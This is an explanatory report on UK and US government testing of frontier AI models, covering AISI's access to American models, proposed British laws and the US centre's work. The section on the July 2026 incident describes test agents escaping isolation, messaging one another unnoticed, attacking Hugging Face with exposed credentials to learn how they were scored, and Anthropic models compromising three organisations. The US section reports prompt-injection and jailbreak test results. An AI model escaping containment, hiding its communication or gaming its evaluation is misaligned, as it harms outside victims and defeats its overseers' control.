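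Narayan said the talks had been about how to "retain" access, which suggests that AISI had never fully lost it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, another Bloomberg article, called the result a reversal of US policy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, wrote that access returned after 17 days. The 17 days run from the Politico report, and access returned about six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

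The only model Narayan named comes from Google, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His example shows that AISI was testing a new American model, but not that either of those two companies had started sharing again. AISI's October investigation of the July incident offers a better clue about Anthropic, because it included results for Mythos 5.1. By then AISI either had the model or had arranged for someone to run its tests on it.

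Asked about access, Narayan described a long-standing relationship with the United States built on trust. He also said that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He based his confidence on "the conversations we've had", which a later administration, or the same one if it changed its mind, could disregard.

### Would a legal power have prevented it?

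AISI has no power to compel access to models, but a British law would probably have done less to help it keep its access to American models in September than the law's supporters might hope. The Commons committee that investigated AI safety also wants a new regulator able to delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

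Even if parliament had already required every developer of a frontier model to give AISI access before release or pay a fine, Anthropic could still have refused to hand over Mythos 5.1. Parliament can pass a law that applies to a company abroad, but British inspectors have no power to enter an American data centre, and American courts do not generally collect another country's fines. Britain could pursue any money and property the company had in Britain, which might make refusal expensive but would not give AISI the model. British law is easier to enforce against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American.

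Much would also depend on whether Washington asked or ordered Anthropic to hold the model back. A British legal duty would have carried some weight against a request, because the company could have told the White House that it had no choice. The difference between a request and an order is not always clear. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the administration was choosing which organisations could use frontier models. The White House called this voluntary, but people familiar with the matter disagreed.

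Lutnick's letter in June showed that the US government could also issue an order. Under such an order, Anthropic would break American law by giving AISI the model and British law by withholding it. A company headquartered in the United States would almost certainly obey Washington. The British law would still have forced the White House to issue a formal order against a close ally, which is harder to defend than a quiet request. That might deter an administration that did not care very much about the outcome.

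#### The British market

A more practical law would forbid companies to offer a frontier model to British customers until AISI had tested it. Countries control imported food in roughly this way, since they cannot inspect every foreign farm but can turn a shipment away at the port.

This would not have worked for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it to anyone in Britain. The European Union has the strongest law of this kind, yet in September Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the older Mythos 5. The comparison with Britain is imperfect, since the EU AI Office holds the legal powers, not ENISA.

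Parliament could go further and let a regulator suspend a company's other products until the company handed over the model it was withholding from Britain. Claude's British subscriptions would then give Britain some leverage over access to Mythos 5.1. But British businesses that depend on Claude would suffer if the regulator carried out the threat. Anthropic would also have to weigh losing its British sales against angering the US government, which had made it suspend two models for all its customers in June. The threat might persuade a company that was merely reluctant, but it would be much less effective against one acting on the wishes of the White House.

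Controlling access to the British market also does little to reduce some of the risks that AISI studies. If a company sells a model in the United States but not in Britain, a criminal in a third country may be able to use it to attack a British hospital. Companies could also launch in Britain a few months late, and AISI would be testing models that people elsewhere already had.

A legal power would be most useful where a company sells in Britain, Washington has no objection, and the company is short of time or dislikes being tested. The missed early access that the press reported in 2024 may have been such a case. A law could also require companies to tell ministers, in confidence, when they are withholding a model and why. That would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, but ministers would have known sooner whether the obstacle was Anthropic or the White House.

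At a press conference on 12 October, someone asked Narayan whether domestic safeguards were futile without closer alignment with the United States. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, he called them "an important part of the toolkit" and said Britain would go further than its allies where public safety required it. But seven weeks later the government was still asking for cooperation. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

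Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather AISI depended less on early access. They want it to help British firms that test AI systems and to develop Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. No foreign government could easily interrupt that work. But British ministers would still need the developer's consent, and at times Washington's, to learn what a new model can do before its release.

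## Proposals to give the UK institute legal powers

A British law could not have guaranteed AISI a copy of Mythos 5.1, but it could help in easier cases. Labour promised such a law in 2024, but by early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill on frontier AI, and AISI had no statutory footing or powers of compulsion. MPs and peers have made several proposals, most of which would give the new powers to a minister or a new regulator rather than AISI.

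### The promised bill

The Conservative government that created AISI had begun to doubt that voluntary cooperation was enough. In February 2024 it said it would consider binding requirements for companies developing the most powerful systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. That May, the Commons science committee urged the next government to be ready to legislate and wanted to know what would trigger a decision, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it.

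Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. This implied a power to compel those companies, but the manifesto did not specify who would hold it or promise to put AISI on a statutory footing.

The UK government changed its promise in January 2025. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) was a response to a growth strategy that ministers had commissioned from Matt Clifford, an investor and government adviser. In it, ministers said they intended to make AISI a statutory body and would consult on legislation about the critical risks from the next generation of models. They gave spring 2025 as the date. They did not mention any power to make a company hand over a model or delay a launch.

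No bill came that spring, partly because of a dispute over copyright. In July an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records the reply from Feryal Clark, a junior minister, who said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". She did not promise AISI a statutory footing or new powers. Her answer also failed to address the question, because a regulator that checks how a bank uses AI has no authority over the company that built the model.

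Narayan took a similar position in February 2026 in evidence to the MPs and peers of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, transcribed in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which regulators could block an AI system before anyone used it, and his only example was a set of legal conditions on automated decision-making. She pointed out that Britain requires prior approval for medicines. Narayan thought AI was more like the internet, and called AISI's voluntary pre-release tests, combined with later enforcement, "an appropriate starting position". He did not propose new powers or legal status for AISI.

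Burnham took office in July 2026 and gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. By then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI, no longer existed. AISI survived, but no law would have stopped ministers from closing it along with the department.

When Byrne asked in September about the government's plans, Narayan (2026) replied that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without committing to any. The government's reply to a report by the human rights committee was a little clearer. According to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, it did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory footing for AISI. The statutory footing was the more modest of Labour's two promises, and Labour had made it nearly two years earlier.

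### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, an article on a legal news site, reports that the agents found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data.

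The agents got into the live systems that run the site. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that OpenAI later discovered its models had also used exposed login details on other online services. METR investigated in August and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. In AISI's own accident that month, agents had also attacked outsiders because of a test.

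OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its past tests. It found that some of its models had reached the internet and compromised the systems of three organisations. Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left a test environment open when it should have been closed.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), put four sets of questions to him:

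- What did the incident imply for Britain's AI safety framework?
- What reporting requirements applied to such incidents, and were they adequate?
- What had the government discussed with developers about stopping AI systems from bypassing controls, and how confident was it in their testing before deployment?
- Were voluntary commitments still sufficient, or was the government considering statutory requirements?

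The question about reporting is perhaps the most useful. AI developers in Britain have no general duty to report such incidents. The public would probably have heard about this one anyway, because an attack on a well-known company is difficult to hide. Reporting rules matter most for near misses, such as when an agent escapes from a test and harms nobody, because there is no victim to complain and the developer may be the only one who knows.

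The incident also shows a weakness in laws that apply only when a company releases a model. OpenAI's agents did their damage during an internal test, so a power to stop a launch would not have prevented it. A law meant to prevent such accidents has to cover how companies use models internally, which AISI currently has no right to see.

### "Guardrails for growth"

The most detailed plan comes from a committee of eleven MPs from three parties, chaired by Byrne. It held its first hearing on 13 October (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond, and AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials.

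The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) little more than a month later. The report praises AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when public testers and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The developers had assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but Society for Computers & Law notes that the companies use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them.

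The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. Its plan covers ten gaps in British law.

| Gap | What the committee wants | Who would decide or act |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and risks | Limits on the risks that society should accept | Ministers, using technical evidence from AISI |
| No statutory powers for access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems must give independent evaluators meaningful access | Evaluators would get the access, and the regulator would enforce the duty |
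| No independent verification of safety claims | Developers must substantiate their claims | The regulator could require an outside check |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Safeguards that apply during development | The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing |
| No required safety evidence before release | A safety assessment with independent scrutiny, repeated after material changes | Developers would provide it, and the regulator would enforce the duty |
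| No mandatory incident reporting | Mandatory reports of incidents and near misses | Ministers would introduce the duty |
| No power to stop a release | Powers to delay or prohibit deployment and to suspend services | The regulator |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards for such models | The regulator would enforce them |
| Poor liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain, and remedies for people who suffer harm | Ministers would clarify the law |
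| Poor protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns | Ministers would introduce them |

Under this plan, AISI would remain a testing body with no power to impose penalties. As an independent evaluator, it could benefit from the access duty, as could private testers. If a company refused to hand over a model, the regulator could enforce the duty, so AISI would no longer have to wait for the launch and buy a subscription.

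The power to stop would let the regulator interrupt a model's training or testing, block its launch, or suspend it once customers were using it. The power to interrupt testing is the one relevant to the July incident. For an open-weight model, the regulator would have to rely on blocking the launch, because it could not suspend copies that people had already downloaded.

The plan is weakest when it comes to foreign developers. The committee itself observes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. A British regulator could do very little if a company in Beijing put a model's weights online. Google DeepMind, which is easier to regulate, might face stricter supervision than its foreign rivals.

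Any such regulator would have to decide what counts as too dangerous. The committee wants ministers to set the limits, because they answer to parliament, and AISI to supply the evidence. This is sensible, since deciding how much pandemic risk to accept in return for better medicines depends on values as well as laboratory results. But a minister who sets a limit can also relax it when a large investor complains, so it is important that the limits and the evidence behind them are public, as the committee wants.

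The "growth" in the title refers to the committee's argument that businesses will adopt AI fully only if they trust it. Drawing on OECD estimates, the committee calculates that AI could leave the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. This figure is for AI's possible contribution, not for what regulation would add. The argument about trust is more convincing for hospitals and banks, which have more to lose from a bad system, than for chatbots, which people have adopted quickly with little legal protection.

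### Amending the cyber security bill

Writing a new bill takes time, so some politicians have tried to amend one that parliament was already considering, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It updates the rules on protecting essential services such as energy, water and health from cyberattack, and extends those rules to data centres, which Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee. By autumn 2026 the bill had reached one of its last stages in the House of Lords.

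In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that became known as a "kill switch". It would let a minister shut down a data centre or an AI system that threatened lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and practise using it, and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. Eleven MPs and ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, supported the idea.

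Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar power in the Lords. The government resisted, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

The government has a point. A model that runs in a British data centre probably runs in several other countries too, so shutting down the data centre would cut off British users and leave the model working elsewhere. It could also take down unrelated services in the same building. But the power would be easier to enforce than many others, because inspectors can visit British data centres. It would be useful in a fairly narrow set of cases, where somebody was launching attacks from British computers or training a dangerous model on them. It would not help AISI find out which models are dangerous.

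Lord Tarassenko's three amendments would give AISI statutory powers. One reason for them is the attack on Hugging Face. Lord Birt wants a single Office for Cyber Resilience because the bill covers only twelve infrastructure sectors and leaves out much of the economy. The government has rejected the idea of a single regulator.

On 12 October the government announced plans of its own. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), a law firm's digest, reports that the government will "explore" strengthening parts of the bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. The government will also look at how to identify near misses and get people to report them, one of the problems behind Onwurah's questions. The announcement did not commit ministers to changing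 the bill, and it did not offer AISI a statutory footing or a power to compel.

The bill is an awkward place for such a power because it mostly places duties on organisations that need protection from cyberattacks, such as water companies, whereas a power for AISI would have to place duties on companies that develop AI models. Parliament can put both in one act, but a late amendment leaves little time to decide which developers to cover, what AISI may ask for, and how it must protect what it receives.

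### A general AI act or a ban on superintelligence

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which on 14 September called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mainly about discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. For example, the committee heard about prisoner profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and AI systems that flagged workers for discipline without good reason.

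The proposed regulator would oversee AI in every sector. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) write in *AI & Human Rights* that it could test systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones. The three lawyers doubt that one body could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. They also note that developers keep updating AI systems after release, which makes a single approval less meaningful.

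This regulator would have far more to do than the one in "Guardrails for growth", and would spend much of its time on bias, which Kyle told AISI in 2025 not to focus on, and on products that use fairly ordinary models. It could easily neglect frontier models, because it would have complaints about unfair treatment to handle every week, while an attempt to build a biological weapon may never come. But a regulator for frontier models alone would do nothing for a worker who faces discipline because of a faulty system, so Parliament could reasonably decide that it needs both regulators.

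Sobel's third and most drastic proposal is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. It would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities concerned. The government would monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and other inputs that could help someone build such a system.

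The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so someone would have to test whether a system meets the definition. Having AISI test a system only after it was built would largely defeat the purpose of the ban, so the restrictions on precursors matter more than the ban itself. These restrictions are difficult to write because the same chips and training methods also produce useful models. A low threshold would ban much of today's AI industry, but with a high one the government might act too late.

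Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills rarely become law without the government's help. Mondaq, in *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, gave 13 November as the date for the first main debate and expected the bill to go little further.

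The campaign looks somewhat broader than it is because Sobel was involved in three of these proposals. But Byrne's committee came up with its own plan, and dozens of people signed the letter to Burnham.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham would rather start abroad. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the Commons committee chairs, that AI was at a "tipping point". He read parts of a letter AISI had sent him over the weekend. In it, AISI warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that this was highly uncertain, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

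Burnham proposes an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants leaders to agree the compact at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four principles: humans should stay in control of AI and be able to intervene, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public. AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

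*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British bill. There is a decent case for this order, since most frontier developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction and would find one set of rules simpler to follow than many.

But the G20 works by consensus and the United States is a member, so the compact needs the consent of Trump, who had dismissed worldwide AI regulation in September. A text he would sign may contain little of substance. Even a good agreement would probably be a political promise, and parliament would still have to pass a law before anyone in Britain could demand a model or fine a developer. The principle that people should be able to intervene, for instance, does not specify who may order a company to stop.

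Byrne's committee had warned twelve days earlier that seeking an international agreement must not delay protection at home. The government could well pursue both at once. A bill introduced in the next session might take most of a year to pass, and Burnham could arrive in Manchester with a draft law to show the other leaders. Ministers could still amend it if the summit agreed on something different.

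### Should AISI become the regulator?

Anyone proposing legal powers over frontier developers has to decide whether AISI should hold them. It would be simplest to let AISI demand access to models, order changes and impose fines, because it already has the technical staff, knows the companies and would not have to persuade a second body that a test result was alarming.

Supporters of compulsory access argue that voluntary access tends to fail when it matters most, such as when a rival is about to launch or testing may find a problem that is expensive to fix. The missed access in 2024 fits this argument better than the loss of access in September 2026, in which the White House seems to have played a part.

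Opponents include the Tony Blair Institute, whose *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that regulatory duties would threaten AISI's position as a trusted technical body. At present, an engineer at OpenAI can tell AISI that a filter works badly in Welsh, and someone will probably help fix it. If AISI could fine OpenAI for the bad filter, the company's lawyers would want to read that message before it was sent. AISI would receive the information the law required, but companies might stop volunteering anything more.

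Aviation provides some evidence for this fear. In 1975 the American aviation regulator invited pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. Pilots were wary because the same agency could take away their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to collect the reports instead, and it still does. The law also requires airlines and pilots to report accidents, so voluntary and mandatory reporting can exist in the same industry. It seems to help if the body that collects voluntary reports is not the one that punishes pilots.

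The risk that AISI would lose staff is harder to judge. Many of them came to do research and could earn more at an AI company. If AISI became a regulator, its procedures would have to stand up in court, so its testers would spend more time documenting results and answering appeals, and some would probably leave. But legal powers might also attract people who are tired of writing reports that a company can ignore, and guaranteed access to every new model would appeal to many researchers.

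Too much trust is also a danger, because testers who depend on a company's goodwill may become reluctant to embarrass it, and officials may hope to work there one day. In her September letter, Onwurah called it "a clear conflict of interest" that Clifford, whose plan had recommended expanding AISI, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public research funding agency. Clifford does not run AISI, but the case shows how closely the government and the companies are connected.

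Byrne's committee tries to avoid these problems by proposing that AISI test and advise while a new regulator gives the orders. The regulator could also inspect AISI's laboratory, which would be valuable after the accident in July. If AISI were the regulator, it would have to supervise itself or answer to another body.

A separate regulator would need experts who understand frontier models, and would compete for them with both AISI and the AI companies. If it hired too few, it would depend on AISI for every decision. Two bodies are also slower than one, which matters when a developer allows only a week or two for testing. The Tony Blair Institute mentions giving ministers interim powers until a regulator exists. That would be quicker, but a minister is easier for a company or the White House to pressure than an independent regulator.

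Keeping AISI separate from the regulator protects companies' candour only if there are rules about what AISI passes on. If AISI has to report everything, companies will treat the two as one body and go back to dealing with AISI through lawyers. But suppose AISI tests a model under a voluntary agreement and finds that it gives reliable help with making a nerve agent. If AISI may not share that finding, the regulator won't know about a serious danger when it could stop the release. A workable law would probably require AISI to report findings that cross the limits set by ministers, and let it keep the rest between itself and the developer.

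## The US centre in the Commerce Department: its tasks and its place in government

AISI's American counterpart is a small centre within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It has had three names in three years, but its work has changed much less. Like AISI, it tests models by agreement with developers and cannot compel them to do anything. The US government has stronger powers elsewhere. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its authority over exports to restrict two Anthropic models, and its own testers had little influence on the decision.

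### Three names

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after an executive order from President Joe Biden. Its tasks were research, evaluation and guidelines for evaluators, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. Biden's order had assigned some of this work to NIST, such as guidance on red-teaming. Elizabeth Kelly became the first director in February 2024. Two months later Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's work on aligning language models, became head of AI safety. More than 200 universities, unions, nonprofits and other organisations joined a consortium to help the institute.

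Biden's order had also required companies to share safety data on advanced models with the government. Donald Trump repealed it within hours of taking office in January 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports. The institute survived, though its future was uncertain for a while. On Trump's first day, a government memo suggested that agencies consider firing employees on probation, most of them recent hires. Virtually everyone at the institute was on probation, according to *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. The administration later clarified that it was not telling agencies to fire these employees.

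In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave it six tasks:

- develop guidelines for the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and test their models for risks to national security;
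- compare American models with those of adversaries, and follow the international competition;
- look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models;
- coordinate methods and tests with the military, the intelligence agencies and other departments;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The centre put new emphasis on foreign models and foreign regulation but kept the core of its predecessor's job. According to FedScoop, its main role was more or less the same. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) argues that the change was bigger, because the centre was now industry's main point of contact in government, whereas its predecessor had also meant to work with academics and civil society.

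Oduro's own account suggests this change had begun earlier. At the institute's first public workshop in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became one on safety and security. The Hyperdimensional essay, which favoured keeping the institute, also argued that the institute's staff worried about catastrophic risks, while NIST itself worked on bias and misinformation. So the 2025 renaming probably ended very little work on bias at the institute.

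On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The centre was therefore given its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers usually keep the term "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but in American government documents it now covers any AI. The centre's own web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

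### Money, staff and directors

The centre's regular budget is $10 million a year. In 2026 it had about $15 million, because it also got a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. These figures come from *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article on the AI news site Transformer, which also reported that AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. AISI has roughly 100 employees, so the American centre probably has about 30.

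The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November, instead found that AISI's annual budget was about eight times the regular $10 million. Both comparisons imply that AISI gets $80 million to $90 million a year.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, head of NIST since 30 June, took over as acting director and still held both jobs in early November.

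### What it examines

The centre tests for what Lutnick's statement called "demonstrable risks", mainly that AI models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It leads only the unclassified tests. It also judges foreign products against American ones, which AISI does much less.

In September 2025 the centre published its best-known comparison, which tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. In one test, AI agents did ordinary office tasks in a simulated environment, and the testers planted malicious instructions in the material the agents worked with. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or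 gave away the user's login details.

In another test, the centre sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The centre has a stake in such comparisons because one of its tasks is to promote American standards, and a different choice of benchmarks might have produced a smaller gap. This is unlikely to explain the difference between 94% and 8%. But the jailbreak result matters less than it seems, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight and a criminal can remove their safeguards anyway. The hijacking result is more useful to an ordinary company, which would be harmed if its AI assistant followed instructions in a stranger's email.

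The centre's less visible work includes guidance it has published on the statistics of evaluations. NIST also lists an agreement under which the centre helps the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before federal agencies buy it. This role in purchasing may be the centre's best source of leverage over companies, because the government can decline to buy a product even if it cannot force the company to improve it.

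### Agreements it cannot enforce

Under Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not require anyone to publish the results and did not cover every frontier developer. In May 2026 the centre announced that it would also test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, but the White House told it to take the announcement down. The agreements may still be in force, but the department's website no longer shows what they contain.

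No act of Congress gives the centre its tasks, although several bills would. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could rename it and change its mission with a press release, but he could not impose a legal duty on OpenAI that way. The centre therefore depends on companies to provide models and on other officials to take an interest in the results. Transformer wrote that nobody in the federal government or at the companies had a legal obligation to listen to it.

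Transformer also compared the safety documents released with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The documents listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that the American centre had found. The centre may have found nothing new, which is plausible because it has a third of AISI's staff. But a developer may also leave out a finding that officials want to keep secret, so the documents are rather weak evidence about the quality of the testing.

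### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Most of it is about protecting computer systems from attackers who use AI. Section 3 is about the models themselves. The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to design a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the order, a release can go like this:

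1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Officials assess the model's hacking ability with the classified benchmark.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
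5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include a power company that needs time to repair its software before attackers have a similar model.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that gives the government only two days with the model has still taken part. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

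The order does not name the centre, and it mentions the Commerce Department only as one of the bodies to consult, through NIST, about the design. The department is not among those the NSA director must consult before designating a model. The threshold also leaves out biology and chemistry. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, even though the centre tests for that danger.

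A developer who knew the benchmark questions could train a model to score just under the threshold, which is a good reason to keep them secret. But the secrecy also prevents outside experts from checking whether the threshold is sensible. The Congressional Research Service also warned that the scheme would miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short.

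Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This only stops officials from treating the voluntary scheme as legal authority for a compulsory one. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, one of which Lutnick used ten days later.

### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

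Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology to another country. The rules also treat sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. This is why Lutnick's letter of 12 June also covered foreigners inside the United States, which led Anthropic to cut off all its customers.

The centre's testers had little influence on these events, although Transformer reports that they seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that somebody briefed Fall on what it could do. By Transformer's account, the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, treasury secretary Scott Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Even Lutnick, who signed the letter, apparently had less influence than some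 of the others.

Fall then held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access, and the controls were gone by the end of June.

Later that month, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Officials had to approve each organisation that got access, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that worried the government.

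One argument for the controls is that they let the government act within days, while Congress might need years to pass a licensing law. A model that is very good at hacking can do a lot of damage in that time. But the government published no standard that the models had failed, so the next developer could not look up what it would have to do to avoid the same treatment. Five Democratic senators later asked the White House for its criteria and for the basis of the restrictions on Anthropic.

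Export controls are also poorly suited to the risk. Read literally, the letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security team lost access. An export rule restricts who may have a company's model, but it doesn't require the company to submit the model for testing or repair its safeguards.

The Commerce Department could link its testing to its export powers without a new law. In his 2025 statement, Lutnick already expected the centre to work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles the department's export controls. If the bureau had to ask the centre for a written assessment before restricting a model, the testers would gain influence over the decision, though a secretary could still overrule them.

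### The framework nobody has published

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August, and an official told Axios that it was complete by then (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August the White House went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. People at the meeting were reportedly still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so it was not entirely clear how final the text was.

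The White House planned to show the details of its AI framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order does not require publication. The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The framework covers only closed models, according to one of the few details to leak. Two people at the August meeting told reporters that the government would not, for now, ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models. This is a strange gap, since open-weight models can't be recalled once they are released. It makes a bit more sense given that many of the strongest ones come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to hand them to the NSA. But Meta and Nvidia also release open-weight models, and both had staff at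 the meeting.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn which companies the framework covered, what the criteria were, or who the trusted partners were. The choice of trusted partners also matters to allies. When Axios asked in August whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, nobody would say. A month later, the White House wanted new models kept from AISI until American officials had reviewed them.

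The reasons for keeping the benchmark secret do not apply to every part of the framework. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how long a review takes or how the government protects a company's trade secrets.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the result a system of "soft compliance". As 高 summarises her view, companies join voluntarily but have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. The events of June support this view. They also suggest why a company might like the framework, since a month of cooperation harms its business less than losing every customer overnight.

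### The halt to public assessments

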